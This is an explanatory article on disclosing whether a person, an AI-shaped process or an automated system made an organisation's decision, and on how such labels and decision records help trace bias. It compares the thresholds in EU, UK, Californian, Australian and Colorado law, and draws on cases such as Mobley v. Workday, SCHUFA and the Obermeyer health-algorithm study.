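# Disclosing whether a person or an AI made an organisation's decision, and how that helps trace bias

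## What it means to say who made a decision

Companies and public bodies make many decisions about people, such as whom to interview, lend to, insure or investigate, and whose benefits to stop. Until fairly recently, staff made nearly all of these decisions. Software now does some or all of the work, and the people affected usually cannot tell. A growing number of laws and policies ask organisations to say whether a person or a machine decided. One reason is that bias from a manager's habits has to be investigated and corrected differently from bias in a statistical model.

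### One rejection, three ways to reach it

Suppose a woman applies for a customer-service job at an insurer, along with about 400 other people. Four days later, the company emails her to say that it has considered her application carefully and will not be taking it further.

A rejection is a human decision if, for example, a recruiter opened the applications in the order they came in, read one, thought the applicant had too little experience and clicked "reject", and no software had scored or sorted the applications beforehand.

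A program might compare every CV with the job advert and give each applicant a score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well they fit the job. If a recruiter sees that an applicant scored 54, skims her CV and rejects her, the rejection is an AI-shaped decision. A person makes such a decision, but only after an automated system has scored, ranked or filtered the options, or recommended one.

Or the insurer had set a threshold, or cut-off score, of 60, and the program sent the email to everyone who scored below it. Nobody looked at her CV. This is an automated decision, meaning it takes effect without a human weighing the case.

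The email is the same, word for word, in all three.

"Automated system" here means any software that scores, ranks, recommends or decides, whether or not it is AI. Software that applies a fixed rule someone typed in, such as "reject anyone without a driving licence", can produce an automated decision. A learned model's rule instead comes from past examples, called training data. Developers might give a machine-learning program ten thousand old applications, each marked with whether the company hired the person. The program finds which features went along with being hired, and the resulting model scores new applicants accordingly. The recruiters who handled the old applications therefore influence the new scores, even if they no longer work there.

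Not everyone separates AI-shaped decisions from automated ones. The *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the UK government's advisory body on data and AI, covers any process where an algorithm "makes, or meaningfully assists, the decision". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, does distinguish them, contrasting a spam filter that removes messages with nobody watching with a bank employee who decides on a loan after seeing a computer's credit assessment. But it adds that many of the discrimination risks are similar, because people tend to follow what the computer recommends. That is a good reason to regulate the two together but not to record them together, because an unfair loan refusal could come from the employee or the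 credit assessment, whereas the spam filter is the only possible source of its own unfair decisions. It is harder to say exactly where the line falls, for example when a recruiter reads the fifty applications an algorithm ranks highest and bulk-rejects the rest, and different laws put it in different places.

Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen applications, and that he got none of them. He applied for one customer-services job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the core of the case go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The court had to take his allegations as true at that stage, and it had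 little more than the timing of the rejections to show who had made them. The judge wrote that emails in the middle of the night supported a "plausible inference that the decision was automated".

More than two years later, the parties still disagree. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), on the news site Bot Mutiny, summarises filings from November 2026 in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Over 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. These are a defendant's arguments, and the court will not hear them until March 2027. Still, the dispute is largely about a fact that each employer could have recorded at the time.

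Saying that software made a decision explains how the outcome came about, but it does not settle who is answerable and is not an excuse. The judge in Mobley's case found nothing in US anti-discrimination law that distinguishes handing a task to software from handing it to a person, and thought that doing so could gut the law. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation likewise wanted leaders to remain accountable whether an algorithm or a team of people makes the daily decisions.

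### Three things people mean by bias

In statistics, bias means that results are wrong on average in one direction. In ordinary use, the word also implies that the skew is unfair, and people have at least three kinds of unfairness in mind.

One kind of bias is unequal treatment of like cases. For example, two applicants send in CVs that are identical except for the name, and the one with the non-European name gets the lower score.

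Another kind of bias is unequal outcomes between groups. If a hundred men and a hundred women apply for a job and the employer interviews 30 of the men and 15 of the women, the selection rate (the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome) is 30% for men and 15% for women. This can happen even if no person or model considers sex. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that trains its software to find "good" employees, defined as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further out, they will be late more often and score worse, even if they outperform their colleagues at everything else.

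The last is unequal error rates, which may not show up in a table of outcomes. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply for a job, 40 in each group are suitable, and the employer interviews 40 from each. The selection rates are identical, but 36 of the younger interviewees are suitable and only 24 of the older ones are. The employer has turned away 4 of the 40 suitable younger applicants (10%) and 16 of the 40 suitable older ones (40%).

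A company can truthfully deny bias in one sense while being biased in another, and each sense requires different evidence. To check for unequal treatment, an investigator needs two cases that match except for group, or a system on which to test such a pair. To check for unequal outcomes, the investigator counts outcomes by group. Unequal error rates are harder to check because they depend on knowing who would have done well, and an employer seldom finds that out about the people it rejected.

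Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat gaps in outcomes and errors more as warning signs than as conclusive findings. They propose that a strong disparity should create a presumption that the organisation must disclose more, which the organisation can rebut. This seems right, because a gap in interview rates alone is a reason to ask questions but may have an innocent explanation.

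### The argument for labelling

A decision label is a statement, attached to a decision or to a type of decision, of which of the three kinds it is. The argument that labels help against bias goes roughly like this:

1. With a label, an investigator knows where to look.
2. From the record of the decision, the investigator can see what went into it.
3. By putting many records together, the investigator can see whether groups fare differently.
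4. With the records and the comparison, the investigator can locate the cause.
5. Once people know the cause, a manager, regulator or court can make someone fix it.

Each step needs the one before it, and each can fail.

If the insurer labels its rejection a human decision, the investigator asks what instructions the recruiter had and what she did with similar applications. If the label is "automated", the investigator can examine the software. As the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation noted, it is possible to change part of the input and reliably test how the algorithm responds, which nobody can do with a person. For an AI-shaped decision, the investigator has to examine both the recruiter and the software, and also find out what the recruiter did with the score.

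A label saying whether a person or an AI made a decision is no help if it is false, and not much help if it is too coarse. For example, a recruiter who reads every CV and often overrules the AI's score would officially get the same "AI-shaped" label as one who clicks through ten recommendations a minute. The second recruiter shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. Staff may also have a motive for this, since following the computer's advice lets them feel less responsible for the result.

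A decision record is the organisation's stored account of one decision, consisting of the inputs, the system version, its output, what the human did and the outcome. For the rejected applicant, it would hold her CV, the score of 54, the threshold and the recruiter's click, if there was one. Often some of this was never kept, or no single organisation has all of it. *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* (Smith, 2025) describes a "many hands" problem in public-sector systems, where the choices that led to a decision are spread across agencies and contractors. Private hiring has the same problem. By Workday's account, two different companies built the three features that the plaintiffs object to, using different training data, and each employer then decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

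No single record can show whether groups fare differently. In Smith's example about benefits, an official can explain exactly why one claimant got nothing, but the explanation may not reveal a skew in the underlying data. An investigator needs many records and needs to know who belongs to which group. That group information is missing surprisingly often. In the age discrimination lawsuit against Workday, the company says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over contains no ages. Leaving such characteristics out of a system does not prevent bias, since a postcode can stand in for race, and the omission can stop an organisation from noticing the problem.

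Labels make it possible to compare the outcomes of decisions made by people with those made by AI, which raw outcomes alone don't allow. Workday has tried a similar comparison. It says the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If the software were causing the harm, one might expect a difference. But the reports come from people who joined a lawsuit about being turned down, so they would show little else at either set of employers. A more informative comparison would use the selection rate for each age group at both sets, which can't be calculated from a list of rejections.

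If older applicants fare worse only where software set the score, that narrows the search for the cause to the system but does not identify it. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation lists several ways bias can enter: the data may reflect past prejudice, it may cover some groups badly, the designers may have chosen an objective that disfavours a group, or staff may reintroduce their own bias when they use the output.

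Knowing that a program made a decision is only a first step in tracing bias, because the program may have copied the bias from people. In the 1980s, a British medical school with far more applicants than places used a computer program to sort them. The program discriminated against women and against applicants with non-European names. The sorting could fairly have been described as automated, but Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the program reproduced the pattern in earlier admission files, from when people did the selecting. An investigator who relied only on the "automated" label would have blamed the software, and scrapping the software would have returned the work to the selectors who had introduced the bias.

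At the hearing in Mobley v. Workday, the judge asked Workday who would be liable for intentional discrimination if a vendor knowingly sold employers a tool that screened out graduates of historically black colleges, and the employers did not know. On Workday's reading of the law, it appeared that nobody would be. The judge held that a vendor can be liable when employers delegate the rejection of applicants to it, which closes that gap, at least in her court.

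Sometimes a government responds to evidence of bias by restricting the analysis that found it. Computer Weekly's *Algorithmic transparency obligations needed in public sector* repeats an example that Gemma Galdon Clavell, who runs the auditing firm Eticas, had given the publication earlier. A company analysed open French sentencing data and found that some judges tended to punish people of migrant origin more harshly for the same offence. Everyone knew that humans had made these decisions, and the public data linked the pattern to particular judges. By her account, the government did nothing about the bias and banned the use of AI to analyse how judges work.

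### Four audiences

Cofone and Strandburg argue that it is more useful to ask what to disclose, to whom and when than to ask whether to disclose. Four audiences matter for tracing bias.

A notice is information given to the person affected before or after a decision. It lets her correct a wrong date on her CV, ask for a human to look again, or learn which qualification she lacks. It will not show her a pattern, because she sees only one decision. Mobley had to collect a hundred rejections before he had anything like a pattern, and he was still guessing about the mechanism behind it.

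The organisation itself is also an audience for disclosure, because it often does not know about bias in its own decisions until someone sorts them by whether a person or an AI made them and by the group affected. Amazon tested its experimental CV-screening model and found that it disadvantaged women. But organisations have reason not to look very hard, because what they find may expose them to lawsuits, while most of the benefit of looking goes to other people.

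Auditors, regulators and, when a case gets that far, courts can use code, training data and individual records that would be useless or risky to publish, and they can keep this material confidential. They also have interests of their own. Cofone and Strandburg warn that an intermediary meant to watch the decision-maker on the public's behalf can drift from the public's interest, and that it matters who funds the work of independent auditors.

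Journalists, researchers, voters and other members of the public can do little with redacted code, but they can do a good deal with a register (a list of the automated systems in use) and with totals by group. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation wanted the government to require public bodies to publish how they came to use an algorithm, what type it is, where it sits in the overall process and what they did to ensure fair treatment. A citizen could learn from this that a system exists and that someone had thought about fairness. To find out whether one group does worse under it, she would need the outcomes and error rates for each group, which Cofone and Strandburg consider the most important statistics to release.

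## Tests for when a decision counts as made or shaped by AI

An organisation usually has to disclose software's part in a decision only if that part is large enough to meet a legal threshold, which varies widely between laws. Some laws cover only decisions that software makes alone, while others also cover decisions that a person makes after looking at a score. An employer could use the same screening program in Berlin, London, Los Angeles, Sydney and Denver, and owe a rejected interviewee an explanation in only one or two of those cities.

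### Europe and the word "solely"

The oldest version of the test is in France's 1978 data protection law, which barred judges from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of that person. Officials and companies could consult such a profile but could not base a decision on it alone. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive turned the rule for officials and companies into a right that every member state had to grant, covering decisions "based solely on automated processing". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, keeps that phrase in Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still decide by software alone if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly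 consents.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidance finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot escape the article by having an employee click "approve", even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. They said the employee must have the authority and competence to change the result, and that routinely applying the computer's output without influencing it does not count as human involvement.

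Whether an employee had a real part in a decision is a question of proof, and courts can reach different conclusions on the same facts. Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged signs of fraud. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account that members of a risk team had to agree on each case, so the software had not decided alone. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that Uber had not shown what those employees were qualified to judge, and thought their part was little more than symbolic.

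The Court of Justice of the EU widened Article 22 in another way in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit-information agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

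The EU Court of Justice saw that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the loan applicant would have nobody to ask about her score. The lender did not know how the score worked, and the credit agency, which did, would owe her nothing under Article 22 of the GDPR. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was low, which was enough to meet this test. The ruling did not set a minimum, so it is unclear whether a lender that follows the score in 70% of cases would meet it. The lender may not have worked out that percentage.

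SCHUFA matters for tracing bias because it applies the label to the vendor, which holds the information needed to trace it. A vendor cannot avoid the label merely by leaving the last step to its customer. In the American lawsuit, Workday has made a similar argument to avoid liability, saying that its customers make the final decisions.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws. The new text would replace the right with a list of conditions under which organisations may decide by automated means alone. It would also let a company rely on the contract condition even where a human could have made the decision. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to the change. It would not alter the threshold, because the new text keeps the word "solely".

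The UK's rewritten rules on solely automated decisions, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, have been in force since February 2026. They give organisations more freedom to make such decisions, provided they offer safeguards. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the organisation relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations declaring that particular kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful, so the test could change without a new Act.

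### California and Australia

Businesses must comply with California's regulations on automated decision-making technology from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. They define "substantially replace" as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

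Whether a decision counts depends much more on the degree of human involvement than on the type of software. According to an article in the National Law Review, even a spreadsheet can count if it replaces human decision-making. A 2024 draft of California's rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a key factor. The regulators dropped that part, so the rules no longer cover most of what the previous section called AI-shaped decisions.

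From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must describe certain computer programs in their privacy policies. The duty covers any program that uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or that does something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The policy must list the kinds of decisions that programs make alone separately from the kinds they contribute to. Of the five laws, only this one has separate labels for automated and AI-shaped decisions. But the policy describes only types of decisions, so a job applicant can learn that the employer uses a program to rank candidates but not whether the ranking affected the decision about her.

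### What "materially influence" means in Colorado

Colorado's threshold is the lowest for a person who wants to know about her own case. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, and applies when automated decision-making technology (ADMT) is used to "materially influence" one of them. The technology's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision (more than a trivial one), and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law still applies if a person makes the final choice.

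Some of the exclusions are wide. The definition leaves out tools that only summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A language model that condenses a ten-page application into one paragraph can therefore be excluded as long as it produces no score or other inference, even though a summary that omits or dwells on a career break could change the recruiter's decision. Technologies used for fraud prevention under state or federal law are also excluded, so a person may get no label when a fraud system flags their benefits claim for investigation.

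The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, proposed two standards for deciding when a factor is too small to count, or de minimis. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental. The fact that other factors mattered more is not enough. Under Standard 2, a factor may be de minimis if other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

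An employer might score candidates out of 100, with up to 80 points for interviews and up to 20 from an AI tool. The AI score counts under Standard 1, but under Standard 2 the employer could argue that it does not, and so need not be disclosed, because the interviews carry four times the weight. Yet if one candidate gets 60 points for interviews and 10 from the AI, and another gets 58 and 15, the second wins by 73 to 70. That candidate would have lost on the interviews alone, so the AI score changed who got the job. A label meant to help trace bias should depend on whether the AI output changed the result, and the relative weight of the factors is only a rough guide to that.

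The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a lenders' trade body, preferred Standard 2. It objected that Standard 1 would treat nearly every model output in a credit decision as material, even where other factors drove the decision (AFSA, 2026). The Department chose Standard 2 for its interim draft in October.

### A score the recruiter saw is presumed to have mattered

An applicant cannot find out how closely a recruiter looked at her score, and a regulator can only ask the employer, which has the records. Both versions of the August draft therefore contained a presumption, a rule that treats something as true until the other side disproves it.

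The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruitment newsletter, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it produces something like a rank, score or recommendation about a person and the deployer (here the employer) reviews it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding

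- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
- had the authority and the subject knowledge to reach their own view, or
- made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

Rule 6.3 applies this to hiring. If a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score, the presumption still holds because the manager saw the score while deciding. The employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else, the employer has no such evidence.

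This rule will apply to many employers. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that acts for employers, wrote in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the August draft's presumption fits most applicant-screening and résumé-ranking software. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had decided on a candidate, though employers did measure how fast recruiters worked.

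The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, made the most detailed case against the presumption. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) addressed the October draft, in which the presumption applied only if the output was also "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, since the presumption would still apply when a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds. He also thought it would weaken the incentive to have people review decisions at all.

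If a recruiter and a program agree on one applicant, that is very weak evidence that the program influenced the recruiter. If each judges 90% of applicants correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 when both are right, plus 0.1 × 0.1 when both are wrong), even if the recruiter never sees the program's score.

The Chamber may not have gained much by making the point. In the wording Staney quotes, the presumption no longer depends on agreement, and the employer can offer disagreement as evidence. If that is the whole rule, the presumption now begins as soon as the employer looks at the score, whatever it then decides, so it is broader than the version the Chamber attacked.

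The incentive argument is weaker, because independent review rebuts the presumption. An employer whose recruiters reach their own view therefore has a reason to write it down. The August notice suggested a simple method under Standard 1, in which the decision-maker records a judgment before seeing the output. This would also solve the correlation problem, since a judgment made before the score appeared cannot have come from it.

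Crenshaw also asked the Department to confirm that tools applying fixed human rules, such as "if-then" cut-offs, are not covered, because they exercise no discretion. But a fixed rule can disadvantage a group as thoroughly as a learned model. For example, a program that rejects anyone without a driving licence will reject people whose disability prevents them from driving, even for desk jobs. Exempting such rules would remove the label from the automated decisions whose causes are easiest to find.

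By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging stronger rules than the Department had drafted.

### Whether the Colorado rules are in force

The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027. The rules have been adopted, but Staney reported on 3 December that they were not yet final. Some formal steps follow adoption in Colorado. When the same office adopted privacy rules in 2024, it said the Attorney General would issue a formal opinion, the rules would then go to the Secretary of State, and they would take effect 30 days after publication in the state register, according to Byte Back's *New Colorado Privacy Act Rules Adopted* (2024). If the same 30 days apply now, the Department would have had to publish the rules by 2 December to meet the 1 January date in its own draft.

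Enforcement of Colorado's 2024 law is less certain. xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. On 27 April 2026, a magistrate judge acted on the parties' joint request to suspend enforcement (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *Minute Order*, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the state may not penalise or investigate alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.

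Staney treats this stay as still running, but there is reason to doubt that it protects anyone from the new law. The order came 17 days before the governor signed SB 26-189, and *xAI v. Weiser*, a case summary (Gibson, 2026), describes it as a stay of the 2024 law, SB 24-205. According to Gibson, xAI's complaint was largely that liability for unequal outcomes would push companies to adjust their systems by demographic group. The legislature has since replaced that law with one centred on notices, records and review. The Department's conduct also suggests that the new law is not stayed. Its October cover letter promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, a promise it would hardly need to make if a court had already stopped it from enforcing anything.

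However, the new statute is in the same part of the Colorado code as the old one, and the case was still open in June. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI agreed to file its injunction request once the Attorney General had finished making rules, so the argument over the injunction may be about to start. The April order named the old law, so an employer that relied on it to ignore the new one would be taking a risk.

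Enforcement of the law is limited even when it is in full force. According to its official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law gives people no new right to sue. Until 2030, the Attorney General must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix is possible.

### One ranked list under five laws

Suppose a program ranks 400 applicants for a job. The recruiter rejects the bottom 390 without opening their CVs, interviews the top ten with the ranking beside her, and hires one. The table applies each threshold to both groups of rejected applicants, the 390 and the nine she interviewed. It gives the most likely answers, since no court has ruled on these exact facts under any of the newer laws.

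| Law | Threshold | The 390 rejected without an interview | The nine rejected after an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | Decision based "solely" on automated processing, including a score that the user "draws strongly" on | Covered: nobody weighed their cases | Not covered, unless the interviews were a formality |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | "No meaningful human involvement" | Covered: deciding to stop at ten involves no judgment about any of the 390 | Not covered, unless the interviews were a formality |
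| California | Output used without human involvement, on the three-part test | Covered: she analysed no other information about them | Not covered if she understood the ranking, weighed it with the interviews and could depart from it |
| Australia | Program makes the decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it | Covered | Arguable: the ranking got them an interview, but the interview may have settled the matter |
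| Colorado | Output "materially influences" the decision | Covered: the ranking determined who went forward | Presumed covered, because she saw the ranking; interview notes could rebut this |

All five laws cover the 390 and differ only on the nine, but small changes in the recruiter's routine can end their agreement on the 390. If she opens each of those CVs for five seconds before clicking "reject", which takes about 33 minutes in total, the employer can tell European, British and Californian regulators that a person looked at every application. Five seconds should fail both the Californian test, which requires analysis, and the European guidance, but somebody would have to find out that she spent only five seconds. In Colorado the employer would have to show that she did more than that.

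### Whether a broad threshold labels everything

Trade groups argue that Colorado's approach labels so many decisions that the label becomes meaningless. Comments from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) call Colorado's threshold significantly lower than California's, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the two as "vastly different". If an employer scores every applicant and every recruiter sees the scores, every rejection letter will mention AI, and applicants will learn nothing from it that they could not have guessed.

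The narrow threshold is also flawed, because an employer may be able to avoid disclosure by adding a token human review. Suppose an employer rejects 1,000 people in a year. Software alone rejects 600, recruiters reject 300 after a glance at the score, and someone who has seen the score rejects 100 after a proper interview. Colorado's law covers all 1,000, unless the employer rebuts the presumption for the 100 who were interviewed. California's clearly covers the 600, but whether it covers the 300 depends on whether a glance counts as human involvement. If the employer tells recruiters to click through the 600 as well, it may claim that no decision needs the label. This would be as uninformative as labelling every decision, and it wouldn't change who gets rejected.

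Too broad a label wastes an investigator's time on decisions that software barely influenced, while too narrow a label may leave her with no records to examine. This is because record-keeping duties often depend on the same threshold as the label. Colorado companies, for example, must keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years, but only for technology the law covers.

A narrow label also makes the comparison between people and software unreliable. If the employer in the example labels the 600 rejections as automated and the other 400 as human, the human group will include 300 that largely followed the score. If the software marks down older applicants, their lower selection rate will appear in the figures for both people and software. An investigator could reasonably conclude that the recruiters share the software's bias, or even that the software learned it from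 them, when many of the recruiters were only passing it on.

The over-labelling objection holds for labels that only say yes or no, but it is much less persuasive against a broad threshold combined with a statement of what the software did. Colorado requires companies to describe the technology's role to anyone who gets an adverse outcome. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes a model disclosure in which an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that it gave the automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. She can tell that her case differed from that of someone rejected by a cut-off, even though both letters mention AI. An employer could still write "software assisted our team" on all 1,000 letters, and then the objection would hold.

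## From the label back to the data: what a decision record must hold

How accurately a rejection letter can describe the software's part in the decision depends on what the employer stored at the time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To find out why, the bank's investigators first need to know which version of the chatbot was running that day, with what settings, and who had approved it. According to the paper, these facts are scattered across tracking tools, configuration files and email threads in many real organisations.

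### One rejection, field by field

The table shows a completed decision record for the insurer's applicant who scored 54. In this version of her case, the software sends everyone who scores below 60 to a recruiter for a quick look.

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Application 217 of 400, customer-service adviser | Find the other applications for the same job and compare them |
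| Date and time | Score: 5 March 2026, 14:10. Decision: 9 March, 10:42 | Work out which software, settings and instructions applied at that moment |
| Routing | Score below 60, so quick-review queue | See why she got seconds of attention while others got an interview |
| System and version | Outside vendor's CV-matching model, version 3.2 | Rerun the case, and check whether results changed after an update |
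| Inputs and their sources | Customer-service experience: 2 years (program that extracts facts from CVs). Typing test: 71% (online test). Distance from office: 38 km (address on the form) | Check each value against its source |
| Output | 54 out of 100 | Compare it with the scores of similar applicants |
| Threshold | 60, chosen by the head of recruitment on 12 January | Ask why 60, and count who would have passed at 50 |
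| What the recruiter saw | The score and a short profile; CV unopened | Judge what she could have taken into account |
| What the recruiter did | Clicked "reject" after 14 seconds; gave no reason | Separate her contribution from the software's |
| Outcome | Rejection email, 9 March, 10:43 | Confirm that the applicant got the decision the recruiter made |

Anyone with this record can check the decision label. The decision was AI-shaped because a person made it after seeing a score, and the 14 seconds show how little the person added.

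The field for what the recruiter saw is easy to get wrong. The insurer's database holds the whole CV, so a record of the information available to her would suggest that she had weighed all of it.

A version number is useful only if someone still has that version. If the vendor has overwritten version 3.2 with 3.3, an investigator can read in the record that 3.2 gave the applicant 54 points but cannot test what it would have given her with one detail of her application changed.

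The organisation that made the decision also keeps the record, so it could alter the record after a complaint. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small software library that helps detect such changes. It stores each entry with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits an old entry, its recomputed fingerprint no longer matches the stored one, and a checking program detects the mismatch. An organisation that controls the whole log could still recompute every fingerprint from that point on, so it also needs to lodge the fingerprints with an outsider, such as a timestamping service. These checks can't detect an entry that was false when it was first recorded.

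### Working back from the outcome

An investigator first compares the outcome with the software's output. Here the recruiter and the software agreed, and she didn't open the CV, so the investigator moves on to the score. As Ojewale and colleagues point out, an audit trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. To find the cause, the investigator has to change something and see what happens.

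Suppose she reruns version 3.2, changing one input at a time, and finds that six years of experience instead of two would have raised the score from 54 to 67. She then checks the two years against the applicant's CV, which lists six. The extraction program missed four of them because the applicant had spent them at a call centre abroad, under a job title the program didn't recognise.

This is wrong personal data, and correcting it may be all that this applicant needs. But a program that mishandles foreign job titles will mostly make errors about people who have worked abroad, so this error may be part of a bias against that group. The investigator can check by pulling every other record in which the same program supplied the same field.

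An input can be correct but still misleading because of how it was produced. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have no real bearing on strokes, but they appear in the records of people who use a lot of health care. The model may therefore work less well for patients who seldom see a doctor, even if their records are accurate.

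If the inputs are sound, the next place to look is the training data, which may be unrepresentative. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of police records. If officers have stopped people with an immigrant background more often than others, the records over-represent that group, and a model trained on them will predict more crime by its members. Police who follow those predictions will pay more attention to the same neighbourhoods and record more crime there, which makes the next set of training data even less representative.

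A model can also learn past human bias from its training data. Amazon's abandoned CV tool is probably the best-known hiring case. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's engineers had trained it on ten years of CVs sent to the company, most of them from men, and that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The engineers neutralised those terms but couldn't be sure that the model wouldn't find other ways to do the same thing, and Amazon disbanded the team. Records of individual scores would have shown that women did worse, but finding out why required knowing what was in the training data.

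The two faults need different remedies. If the training data contains too few women's CVs, adding more may help. If the recruiters who handled the old applications preferred men, adding more examples of their decisions will only repeat the preference.

To trace a decision back to the training data, an investigator needs data lineage, a record of where the data came from and what people did to it. Developers sometimes publish a datasheet, which describes a dataset, or a model card, which describes a model. Ojewale and colleagues object that these are snapshots, usually compiled by hand for a particular release. Their library instead makes an entry whenever someone registers a dataset, recording its version, origin, number of rows and any processing. Later entries for training runs can refer to that entry. An investigator could then trace the score of 54 to version 3.2, then to a training run,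 and then to a particular set of old applications.

### When the model predicts the wrong thing

Even with accurate, representative data, a developer can train a model to predict the wrong quantity. Researchers call the quantity a model is trained to predict its target, or sometimes its "label", which is unrelated to decision labels. The target is often a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

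Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and they use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one used at a large academic hospital. They had access that outsiders rarely get to the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, and to the patients' later health and costs. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015.

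The software automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of risk scores for the programme. It referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

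The bias came from what the algorithm was trained to predict. It used one year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost the next year, and the hospital treated that as a measure of need. It predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the next year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than equally sick white patients, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as poverty, transport, distrust and doctors' own attitudes. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white one to get the same score.

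An investigator who tested the algorithm against its own target, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) notes that the model would also have passed standard validity checks, because cost is reliable and well measured. The decision record therefore has to state the target as well as the model's accuracy.

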